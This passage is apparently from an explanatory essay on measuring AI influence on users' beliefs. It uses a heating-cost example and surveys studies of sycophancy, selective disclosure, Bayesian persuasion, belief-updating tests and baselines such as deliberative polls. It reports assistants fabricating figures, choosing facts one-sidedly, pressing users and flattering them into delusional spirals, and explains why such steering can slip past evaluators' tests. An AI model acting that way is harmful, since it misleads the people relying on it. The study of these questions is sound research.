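An AI can make errors when it estimates the strength of evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking a model directly for the log of a Bayes factor gave exaggerated values, often with the wrong sign. Having the model score the evidence separately under each answer worked better. The paper also warns against counting related evidence twice. If three articles that favour C all rely on one test with a Bayes factor of 2, together they only justify doubling the odds of C. Multiplying the three factors would wrongly give 8.

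### Good beliefs by bad means

Suppose all the available evidence on heating costs supports (0.20, 0.20, 0.60). Then all four assistants score +0.395, because each brought the homeowner to the warranted credences. The fabricating assistant did so by chance, since it invented its figures.

An evaluator can try to fix this by counting only the genuine evidence in the reply.

| Assistant | r from all relevant evidence | r from genuine evidence in the reply |
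|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Fabricating | 0.395 | −0.360 |
| Selective | 0.395 | Depends on whether r allows for what it left out |
| Pressing | 0.395 | −0.360 |

The fabricating and pressing assistants offered no real evidence about costs. If their recommendations also carry no weight as testimony, the homeowner should have stayed at her prior, and the score is −0.360. The score separates these assistants from the complete one only because the evaluator had already examined their replies, found out where the figures came from and decided what counted as evidence, which is most of the work of identifying the manipulation.

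In experiments where GPT-4o without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, it moved people towards the truth by 12 points on average, even though 11.8% of its claims were false.

Conversely, honest testimony can move a belief toward what the evidence supports but away from the truth. Suppose the complete assistant passes on the result of a respected test, and nobody yet knows that the test used a faulty meter. The evidence available at the time supported C, so the score based on that evidence is +0.395. If A is really the cheapest, the score based on the truth is −0.916. The homeowner's belief became less accurate, but the assistant did not manipulate her. Evaluators should judge the assistant's conduct against the evidence it could reasonably have had, and use the truth to measure whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

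### Varying evidence and pressure separately

An experimenter who writes the scenarios can control the evidence and measure how much of a change it caused, without estimating r. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) did this with language models as the audience. Each of its 36 scenarios has a target statement, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. The model receives new relevant evidence, pressure from someone with a stake in the decision, both, or neither. The pressure adds no facts but pushes towards the same conclusion as the evidence, so the change in the answer alone could not show which of them caused it.

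The effect of evidence is the average change from adding evidence, across the conditions with and without pressure. The effect of pressure is the average change from adding pressure, across the conditions with and without evidence. The models gave a probability from 0 to 100, chose between opposing, uncertain and supporting, and recommended an action. For choices and actions, the scale runs from −1 to 1 and shows how much more often the answer moved towards the intended conclusion than away from it. Bold marks effects whose 95% interval excludes zero.

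| Model and type of answer | Evidence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: probability | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B: choice | **0.35** | **0.12** |
| Qwen3-8B: action | −0.04 | **0.18** |
| Llama3.1-8B: probability | 0.6 | **−8.6** |
| Llama3.1-8B: choice | **0.20** | 0.02 |
| Llama3.1-8B: action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen followed the evidence more than the pressure when it chose a side, but followed the pressure when it recommended an action. A study that measured only its choices would have made it look fairly sound. Combining the effects of evidence and pressure into one number is also risky. Llama's probabilities barely responded to the evidence on average, but evidence minus pressure still came to +9.2, which looks excellent, nearly all of it because Llama moved in the opposite direction to the pressure.

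Both models are small, and Llama made the same choice three times in a row in only 49% of cases. The results also depend on which message is used as the no-pressure comparison. When the comparison message encouraged Qwen to weigh the evidence, the estimated effect of pressure on its choices changed from slightly positive to negative.

The method shows what caused a change but not whether the change was the right size. In simulations, Guo and Cui could not tell how fully a model had used the evidence without knowing how strong the evidence was. A small response might mean the model underused strong evidence or made full use of weak evidence. An evaluator again needs something like r to tell these apart.

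### Yielding to users who are right

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether models change their answers more readily when the user is right than when the user is wrong. They found questions that a model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed with every answer, pushing a wrong answer in the first set and the right one in the second. The user's wording was the same in both sets, apart from the answers and any sources cited.

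The researchers borrowed their measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. H is the share of cases in which the model yields to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it yields to one who is wrong. The function z turns each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

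A model that yields to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. A model that yields to 95% of right users and 79% of wrong ones corrects more of its own mistakes, but its d′ is only 0.84. Its c of −1.23 means that it yields easily whether the user is right or wrong.

The seven models differed widely. Two versions of GPT-6 had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and yielded to wrong users at most 25% of the time. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B yielded to almost everyone, which left too little variation to estimate its d′ reliably.

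When the user named a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to yield, and DeepSeek and the three Ministral models became worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have become better at this. Stronger wording had little effect on most models and made GPT-6 slightly less likely to yield.

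Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if the reasons still seemed sound on a second look. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's rate of yielding to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its rate of yielding to those who were right from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna likewise yielded less to both kinds of user, and its d′ did not improve.

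The two sets contain different questions, and the ones a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, so d′ may partly reflect difficulty. The users also gave no argument that the model could check, so a high d′ in this test means that the model worked out the right answer when challenged, not that it responded well to evidence.

The models did better in a second experiment, where they had something to check. They acted as customer-support agents, and a system message told them whether the user had passed an identity check. Five of the seven never changed an account without a valid check, however hard the user pressed. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the quiz.

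## How a rational user can be steered

A sender can steer even a person who updates their beliefs flawlessly, so tests of whether people update rationally can miss steering. Such tests exist and detect some errors. Rational updating follows a recognisable statistical pattern, and if manipulation works by making people reason badly, it should disturb that pattern. An evaluator can look for the disturbance in users' credences over thousands of conversations. Unlike comparing beliefs with the evidence or the truth, this doesn't require the evaluator to know what the evidence supports or what is true.

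### The martingale property

Someone who updates by Bayes' rule can expect to change her mind, but her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, average to her prior. If she expected tomorrow's news to make her more confident in system C on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence of credences with this averaging property a martingale.

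The consumer test of C from the first section is an example. The homeowner began with a credence of 0.20 in C and gave a good result a probability of 0.15. A good result would raise her credence to 0.60, and any other result would lower it to about 0.129. Her expected credence after the test is therefore 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.129 ≈ 0.20, the same as before it.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this property. For a claim with credence p, they define movement as the squared change in p, added up over successive changes. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.50 and zero at certainty. A Bayesian's expected movement always equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. The proof takes one line. If her credence goes from p to p′, then

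movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

She knows p in advance, and p − p′ averages to zero, so the whole expression averages to zero.

| Result of the test | Probability | New credence in C | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.15 | 0.600 | 0.160 | −0.080 |
| Any other | 0.85 | 0.129 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Average | | 0.200 | **0.028** | **0.028** |

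The two quantities match only on average. A good result would move the homeowner's belief a long way but leave her less certain, because it would bring her closer to 0.50. The equality also holds if KL divergence measures the movement and entropy measures the uncertainty.

Excess movement is average movement minus the average reduction in uncertainty. It is positive when people keep changing their minds without becoming much surer, as they do when they overreact to news or forget what they knew. It is negative when people become sure too easily, as they do when they underreact or favour what they already believe.

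Extreme belief movement can stand out even in one person. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 0.50 has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69. A chatbot user who kept swinging between 0.20 and 0.80 would pass that total after eight swings. No similar test exists for too little movement in one person, because a Bayesian can approach certainty in tiny steps. For example, someone who expects a politician to win unless he makes a gaffe becomes slightly more confident each day without one.

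### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a simpler statistic for language models. They record a model's credence before and after it reasons about a question, and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting credence:

change = M × starting credence + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is zero on average for a Bayesian. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, a credence that starts at 0.80 gains 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.20.

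He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on decisions about whether to accept research papers. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated the credences. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups where a model reasoned step by step on its own. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for ChangeMyView opinions. Forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with scores further from zero, which is some reason to trust the score on questions with no agreed answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show the same link for paper reviews.

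Because the formula includes a constant, its slope doesn't detect a uniform shift in belief. If an assistant raised everyone's credence in C by 0.10, the slope would still be zero. Excess movement would also average zero if the starting credences averaged 0.50. An evaluator would therefore have to check the average signed change as well.

The models in that study mostly reasoned without new evidence. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, gave five frontier models a stream of results from simulated laboratory experiments and found that the models instead overreacted to the data, as shown by negative slopes and positive excess movement. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of results. The two studies are compatible, since a model could entrench when it reasons without new evidence and overreact when results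 arrive. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale standard to a model that sees only its own earlier answers. Under that standard, the model's beliefs should not drift in any direction.

### False alarms

People fail these tests even when nobody is manipulating them. Augenblick and Rabin analysed predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 forecasters and found that beliefs moved 20% more than uncertainty fell.

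One cause may be that people misjudge how strong evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) showed 500 people clues of 16 strengths. People overreacted to clues that pointed to the right answer less than about 64% of the time, and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were. A salesperson can therefore use a weak argument to shift a customer's belief more than the argument justifies. Measuring excess movement can detect this overreaction, but the result would be the same if the customer had found the argument herself. Overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence can also cancel out in an average.

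Errors in reported beliefs also cause false alarms. Akke and colleagues show that noise in measured beliefs makes a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, and they correct both statistics for it. The same kind of error made opinions seem to fall from 80 to 74 in an earlier example. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random errors add twice their variance to excess movement. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 points therefore add 0.02, compared with a real movement of 0.028 in the homeowner's example. This kind of noise pushes slopes down, so it can't explain the positive slopes reported by He and colleagues.

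Even honest teaching can make a rational person look irrational. The martingale property holds from the person's own point of view, but an outside observer will see it only if the person's prior matches how often such claims are true. Suppose that homeowners typically give a credence of 0.20 to C being the cheapest system, although it is the cheapest for 60% of them. An assistant that proved the right answer to each homeowner would raise the average credence to 0.60. Average movement would be 0.40 and the average reduction in uncertainty only 0.16, so the homeowners would look irrational even though the assistant had corrected a common mistake.

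### The prosecutor's investigation

Passing the test also proves little. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her credence reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

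Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation settled every case, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less precise investigation, which incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge knows this, so her credence that each incriminated defendant is guilty is exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent.

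| | No investigation | Prosecutor's choice | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions per 100 defendants | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts per 100 defendants | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Expected movement | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Expected reduction in uncertainty | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Expected KL of posterior from prior (nats) | 0 | 0.195 | 0.611 |

The judge's credences average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as the martingale property requires. Movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to an average of 0.15, so there is no excess movement.

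KL divergence ranks the two investigations in the wrong order for measuring steering. Full disclosure scores about three times as high as the prosecutor's choice, although the prosecutor's choice produces twice as many convictions. A developer who trained an assistant to keep its average KL low would reward it for withholding information.

Scoring the judge's credences against the truth doesn't reveal the prosecutor's steering either. The judge's credences are well calibrated, so her log score improves by 0.195 on average. Her final posterior is also warranted by the evidence she has seen. But her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had acquitted everyone, because the investigation prevents 30 wrongful acquittals and causes 30 wrongful convictions.

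The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts whenever her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt his chances, since she would have acquitted anyway. He can therefore make her certain of innocence in 40 cases and leave just enough suspicion for her to convict in the other 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can design any investigation can give a Bayesian any distribution of posteriors that averages to her prior.

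A heating company could do the same with a product test. Suppose customers start with a credence of 0.20 that system C is the cheapest, and buy it if their credence reaches 0.50. The company commissions a test that C always passes if it is the cheapest system and passes a quarter of the time if it isn't. C then passes for 40% of customers, who each correctly conclude that there is a 0.50 chance it is the cheapest, and buy it. The company sells twice as many systems as it would if every customer knew the truth.

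### Whether the judge is manipulated

On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge, because the judge knows how and why he chose the investigation. He doesn't give her a false belief either. Klenk's account suggests that he does manipulate her, because he picked the investigation for the convictions it would bring and was indifferent to how well it would show her the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a sender who acts "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but they don't define manipulation.

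The judge herself has little to complain about, because she is right as often as she would have been without the investigation and can protect herself by demanding stronger proof. If she convicted only at a credence of 0.90 or higher, the prosecutor could get about 3 innocent people convicted per 100 defendants instead of 30. The innocent defendants have a much better complaint, but it is about harm and unfairness rather than manipulation. "Steering" seems a better word than "manipulation" for what happens to a judge who understands all of this.

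A rational user's understanding depends on the strong assumption that the sender commits to a way of gathering evidence and cannot distort the result. Kamenica (2019) notes that this assumption gives the sender more power to commit than other models of communication do. The assumption is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register their trials in advance to publish in major journals. A chatbot's developer also sets one policy for many conversations, but users usually can't inspect it.

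AI systems can learn to persuade in settings modelled on this theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained language models to argue for a claim to another model, the receiver, and rewarded them according to the receiver's final stance. The training made even a 3-billion-parameter model significantly more persuasive. Cheng and You stress that selective disclosure can work without deception, but their reward did not depend on whether the sender was honest. Because the receiver was a small language model, the result is weak evidence about people.

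### When the user doesn't know how the sender selects

The same true fact can justify different conclusions, depending on how the sender chose it. Suppose the selective assistant has two new facts about heating costs in each exchange. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring C if C is the cheapest system and a 40% chance if it isn't. The assistant never lies, but it mentions a fact that favours C whenever it has one.

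| What the assistant mentions | Chance if C is cheapest | Chance if C isn't | Bayes factor if the user knows the policy | Bayes factor if she assumes a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that favours C | 84% | 64% | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| A fact that counts against C | 16% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Suppose C is not the cheapest, and two users read the same messages and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first assumes that the assistant picks facts at random. Her log odds that C is the cheapest rise by an average of 0.11 per exchange, and after 100 exchanges she will usually be almost certain that it is. The second knows the assistant's policy, so she treats each favourable fact as weak evidence and each unfavourable one as strong evidence. Her log odds fall by an average of 0.12 per exchange.

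Statistics on users' credences could detect this kind of selection in some cases. Suppose C is the cheapest system for half of all users, and they all start with a credence of 0.50. After one exchange, users who assume the choice was random would have an average credence of about 0.55. Excess movement would not reveal this change, because it is always zero for a single change from 0.50. The average signed change would reveal it, but it would also shift if an honest assistant corrected a common mistake.

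### Sycophantic chatbots and ideal users

Many chatbots are sycophantic: they tend to agree with users and validate their opinions. A sycophantic chatbot need not steer the user toward any particular belief, since it supports whatever she says. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether sycophancy alone can make a rational person dangerously confident in a false belief. One of the cases that prompted their study was that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking with a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

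In their model, a claim is true and the user starts with a credence of 0.50 in it. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing "true" or "false" in proportion to her current credences.
2. The chatbot sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports something about one of them. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
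4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. They call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral.

They began with a chatbot that can invent facts and a naive user who assumes it is impartial. With no sycophancy, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. At π = 1 they happened half the time, because the chatbot amplified whichever opinion the user voiced early on. Even at π = 0.1, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, so some of the harm came from the agreement and not just from the false claims.

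Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals, but the effect of sycophancy was still significant at π = 0.1. The chatbot could still choose the fact that suited the user's opinion.

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a correct understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. She didn't know π, so she estimated it from the conversation while she updated on the claim. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot could invent facts, they were still significantly more common than the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 they declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. When the chatbot was restricted to true facts, spirals were significantly more common than the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful sycophant was more effective on this suspicious user than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest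 this is because selection among true facts is harder to detect.

If a Bayesian user's assumptions about the sender are correct, it is hard to make her nearly certain of a falsehood but much easier to push her just past a moderate threshold. By the martingale property, the chance that she ever reaches a given credence in a false answer is at most her starting odds on that answer divided by the odds at that credence. A rise from 0.50 to 0.99 takes the odds from 1:1 to 99:1, so the limit is about 1%, averaged over the values of π that she considers possible. For the prosecutor's judge, the odds of guilt start at 3:7 and the threshold is 1:1, so the limit is three in seven, which is exactly the share of innocent defendants whom the prosecutor gets convicted.

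A small risk per conversation can still affect many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots. But the rates in the simulation are not estimates for real users. The simulated user has no source except the chatbot. Real users are not ideal Bayesians, and real chatbots also flatter people in ways that don't involve choosing evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. This figure measures how common such flattery was in conversations that went wrong, not how much of the harm it caused.

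### Evidence generated to fit a hypothesis

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a user who states a hypothesis to a chatbot, choosing each hypothesis with probability equal to her credence in it. The chatbot then draws an example as if that hypothesis were true, and she treats the example as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that her expected posterior equals her prior, so she satisfies the martingale property while learning nothing about the world.

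The proof works because the chatbot's examples appear exactly as often as the user would expect. Suppose homeowners have a credence of 0.20 that system C is the cheapest, and it is the cheapest for 20% of them. A fifth of them suggest C and receive evidence for it, while the rest suggest that it isn't the cheapest and receive evidence against it. If this continues long enough, 20% become certain that C is cheapest and 80% become certain that it isn't.

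An assistant that proved the right answer to everyone would also leave 20% of homeowners certain that C is the cheapest and 80% certain that it isn't. For both assistants, the average movement is 0.16, the average KL divergence from the prior is 0.50 nats, and there is no excess movement. But every homeowner with the honest assistant is right, compared with only 68% of those with the sycophant (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). An evaluator can tell the two assistants apart by checking the answers, but not by examining how the credences moved.

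The tests are completely unable to detect this steering only if users state each hypothesis about as often as their credence in it implies. If the homeowners always stated the answer they thought more likely, their credences would drift towards certainty in it, and the tests could detect that drift.

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's classic puzzle. Participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences after the first. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14, both of which fit the true rule.

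| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version enthusiastically praised participants' thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The uninstructed chatbot had about the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses, which suggests that ordinary models tend to confirm guesses without being told to. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as people who used the uninstructed chatbot.

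Most people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they knew they had a problem. Their confidence changed about ten times as much as that of people with the uninstructed chatbot, so the size of a change in confidence is again a poor guide to which influence was worse. The comparison is rough, because participants rated their confidence in whichever rule they favoured at the time, and 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in how often people found the rule after seeing confirming or disconfirming sequences was also not statistically significant.

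The experiment supports the idea that selected examples can mislead people, but it doesn't show that participants updated their beliefs rationally. Wason's puzzle is famous for showing that people tend to look for confirmation, even without a chatbot. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and nobody had a cherished belief to defend. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that true evidence can mislead AI agents too.

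### Faults in updating and faults in selection

If the homeowner treats a weak argument as a strong one, or becomes more confident in C because the pressing assistant repeats itself, she is updating incorrectly. Tests of rational updating are designed to detect these errors, and better reasoning would protect her from them.

The naive users in these models wrongly assume that the sender shows them a fair sample, but they update correctly from that assumption. Reasoning more carefully from it would lead them to the same false belief. A warning can help, as it did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but it has to tell users how the sender selects what to show them. A general reminder that chatbots make mistakes would prepare them for false claims but not for a one-sided selection of true ones.

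The judge and the suspicious user make neither mistake, so only the sender's selection of facts remains, and an evaluator has to look for it in the sender's behaviour. A sycophant chooses facts based on the user's opinion, so the evaluator can ask the same question twice, once leaning towards C and once against it, and compare the facts in the replies. That comparison would miss the bias of a company's assistant that favours C with every customer. To detect that bias, the evaluator needs to know what else the assistant could have said.

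## Baselines for acceptable influence, and their use in training and law

An evaluator who doesn't know which heating system is cheapest can still ask how the homeowner's beliefs would have changed under a process that people already accept. That process is the baseline, and the evaluator holds the assistant responsible for the difference between its effect and the baseline's. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer, but someone has to choose the baseline.

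### No change

The simplest baseline is what the homeowner believed before the conversation, and any change from it counts against the assistant. By this standard, an honest comparison of heating costs is as bad as invented figures. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, such as when a news service keeps its readers informed.

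It can also give a lie a better score than the truth. In the earlier example, where C kept breaking down in the test, an honest assistant would let the homeowner's credence in C fall from 0.60 to 0.30, a KL divergence of 0.184. The assistant that lied about who had paid for the test would leave the credence at 0.60, a divergence of zero. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged might lead them to stop users from changing their minds, even when users want to.

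### Change without the system

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare how users' preferences change under a recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos they see, with how those preferences would have changed without it. Training a recommender to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers list a few "safe shifts" that they have some reason to trust, without trying to define good and bad shifts in general, and flag any recommender whose effects differ greatly from those on the list. Because the list is incomplete, the method will also flag some harmless recommenders.

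Ideally, the safe shift would be how a user's preferences would develop if she could see all the content and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers substitute a recommender that picks content at random. They then calculate how much a user would have valued the items she chose under the real recommender if her preferences had developed under the random one.

They tested this on simulated users. One recommender learned only to maximise engagement. Another was also rewarded for showing content that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would develop if shown random content.

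| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three goals | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got about 30% less engagement and stayed much closer to what users would otherwise have wanted. But it was trained on the measures in the last two columns, so its higher scores there show that the training worked and don't establish that users were better off. The researchers also built the simulation so that a recommender would gain from shifting preferences, which may not be true of every real one.

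The meaning of "without the system" is also disputable. Carroll and colleagues later acknowledged that it could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and that people's natural shifts might make them more polarised. A baseline of this kind is only as acceptable as whatever the person would have done instead. Without the assistant, the homeowner might have searched the web, asked a neighbour or talked to a salesman for C. If the salesman would have taken her credence in C to 0.70, then an assistant that takes it to 0.60 with invented figures appears to have moved her away from C.

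### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a similar baseline to remove a system's reason to influence people. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for that part and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples.

Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z_a), where a is the system's action, Z_a is the delicate state that results, and U is the reward. Farquhar and colleagues instead maximise

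U(a, Z_ā),

where ā is a default action. The system still gets credit for its other effects, but the calculation treats the delicate state as if the default action had been taken.

The simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the new objective, the person's position is the delicate state, and the calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the actual delicate state.

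A heating company could apply this to an assistant rewarded for selling C. The company would calculate the reward as if the homeowner's credence in C were what it would have been after a neutral reply, so the assistant would get no reward for persuading her.

Removing the incentive doesn't prevent the influence. Farquhar and colleagues say the result is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In their simulation of a content recommender, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed the drift in these users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an assistant with no reason to sell C could still mislead the homeowner by leaving out servicing costs to keep its answers short.

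The method is also unsuitable when the system's purpose is to change beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to affect what students believe. The homeowner likewise wants the assistant to change her beliefs about heating costs. Treating beliefs as delicate state makes more sense for those she didn't ask about, such as her politics or her trust in consumer groups.

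### Deliberation

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. A random sample of citizens rates a set of proposals, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions competing experts, and then rates the proposals again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting changes in opinion as a baseline for AI influence. This baseline is appealing because people who disagree about which way opinion on taxes should move may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change it.

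The benchmark uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics concerned chatbots, and the rest were US policy issues such as taxes, voting and energy. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned about three-quarters of them to discuss a topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. The control group chatted with the same models about travel.

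| Result | US policy | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a person's change (0 to 10 scale) | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| People who said their views had changed | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Association with shifts in the polls | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| The same association in the control group | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |

The figures of 0.94 and 1.30 are before-and-after changes among people who discussed the topic, and the control group's change has not been subtracted. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change would be about 1.1 even if nobody's opinion had moved. These figures alone are therefore a poor measure of the models' influence, although Hewitt and colleagues also report that the models shifted views significantly relative to the control group.

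The comparison with the polls is more reliable because it uses the average signed change on each proposal, where random errors largely cancel out. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after conversations with AI. The control group showed no such pattern, so the cause seems to be discussing the topic, not just using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

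The AI conversations did not reproduce the polls' effect on polarisation. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change not distinguishable from zero. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, though this rise did not differ significantly from the control group's (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than human opponents do, but did not test this.

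A positive correlation is also a weak standard, because it would be the same if an AI moved every opinion ten times as far as the polls did, or added an extra two points of support to every proposal. Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar outcomes don't show similar mechanisms. Kroner Dale and colleagues add, in their article about the project, that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. The polls are also limited because experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials and all the participants were American. The results go out of date too, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

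An AI might also inform people better than a poll does, and it would then be wrong to penalise it for differing from the poll. For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models on the benchmark. A model trained to match the polls could learn which way opinion moved on each proposal and push users in that direction by any method that worked. The researchers treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern, but they don't consider a perfect correlation ideal.

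### Disclosure

Another possible baseline is what the person would believe if she knew how the assistant was influencing her. Suppose the homeowner's credence in C rises from 0.20 to 0.60 with each of the four assistants. It would have reached 0.30 if she had only thought about the question, and 0.50 after an afternoon with an engineer and neighbours who own each system. Suppose also that learning how the selective assistant chose its facts would lower her credence to 0.40, and that learning that the figures were invented or the deadline was false would lower it to 0.30. The table shows how far her credence of 0.60 is above each baseline.

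| Baseline | Complete | Fabricating | Selective | Pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Thinking alone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deliberation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Disclosure | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Disclosure is the only baseline here that separates the assistants, because the others don't depend on what the assistant did. Applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but someone has to know the method to disclose it.

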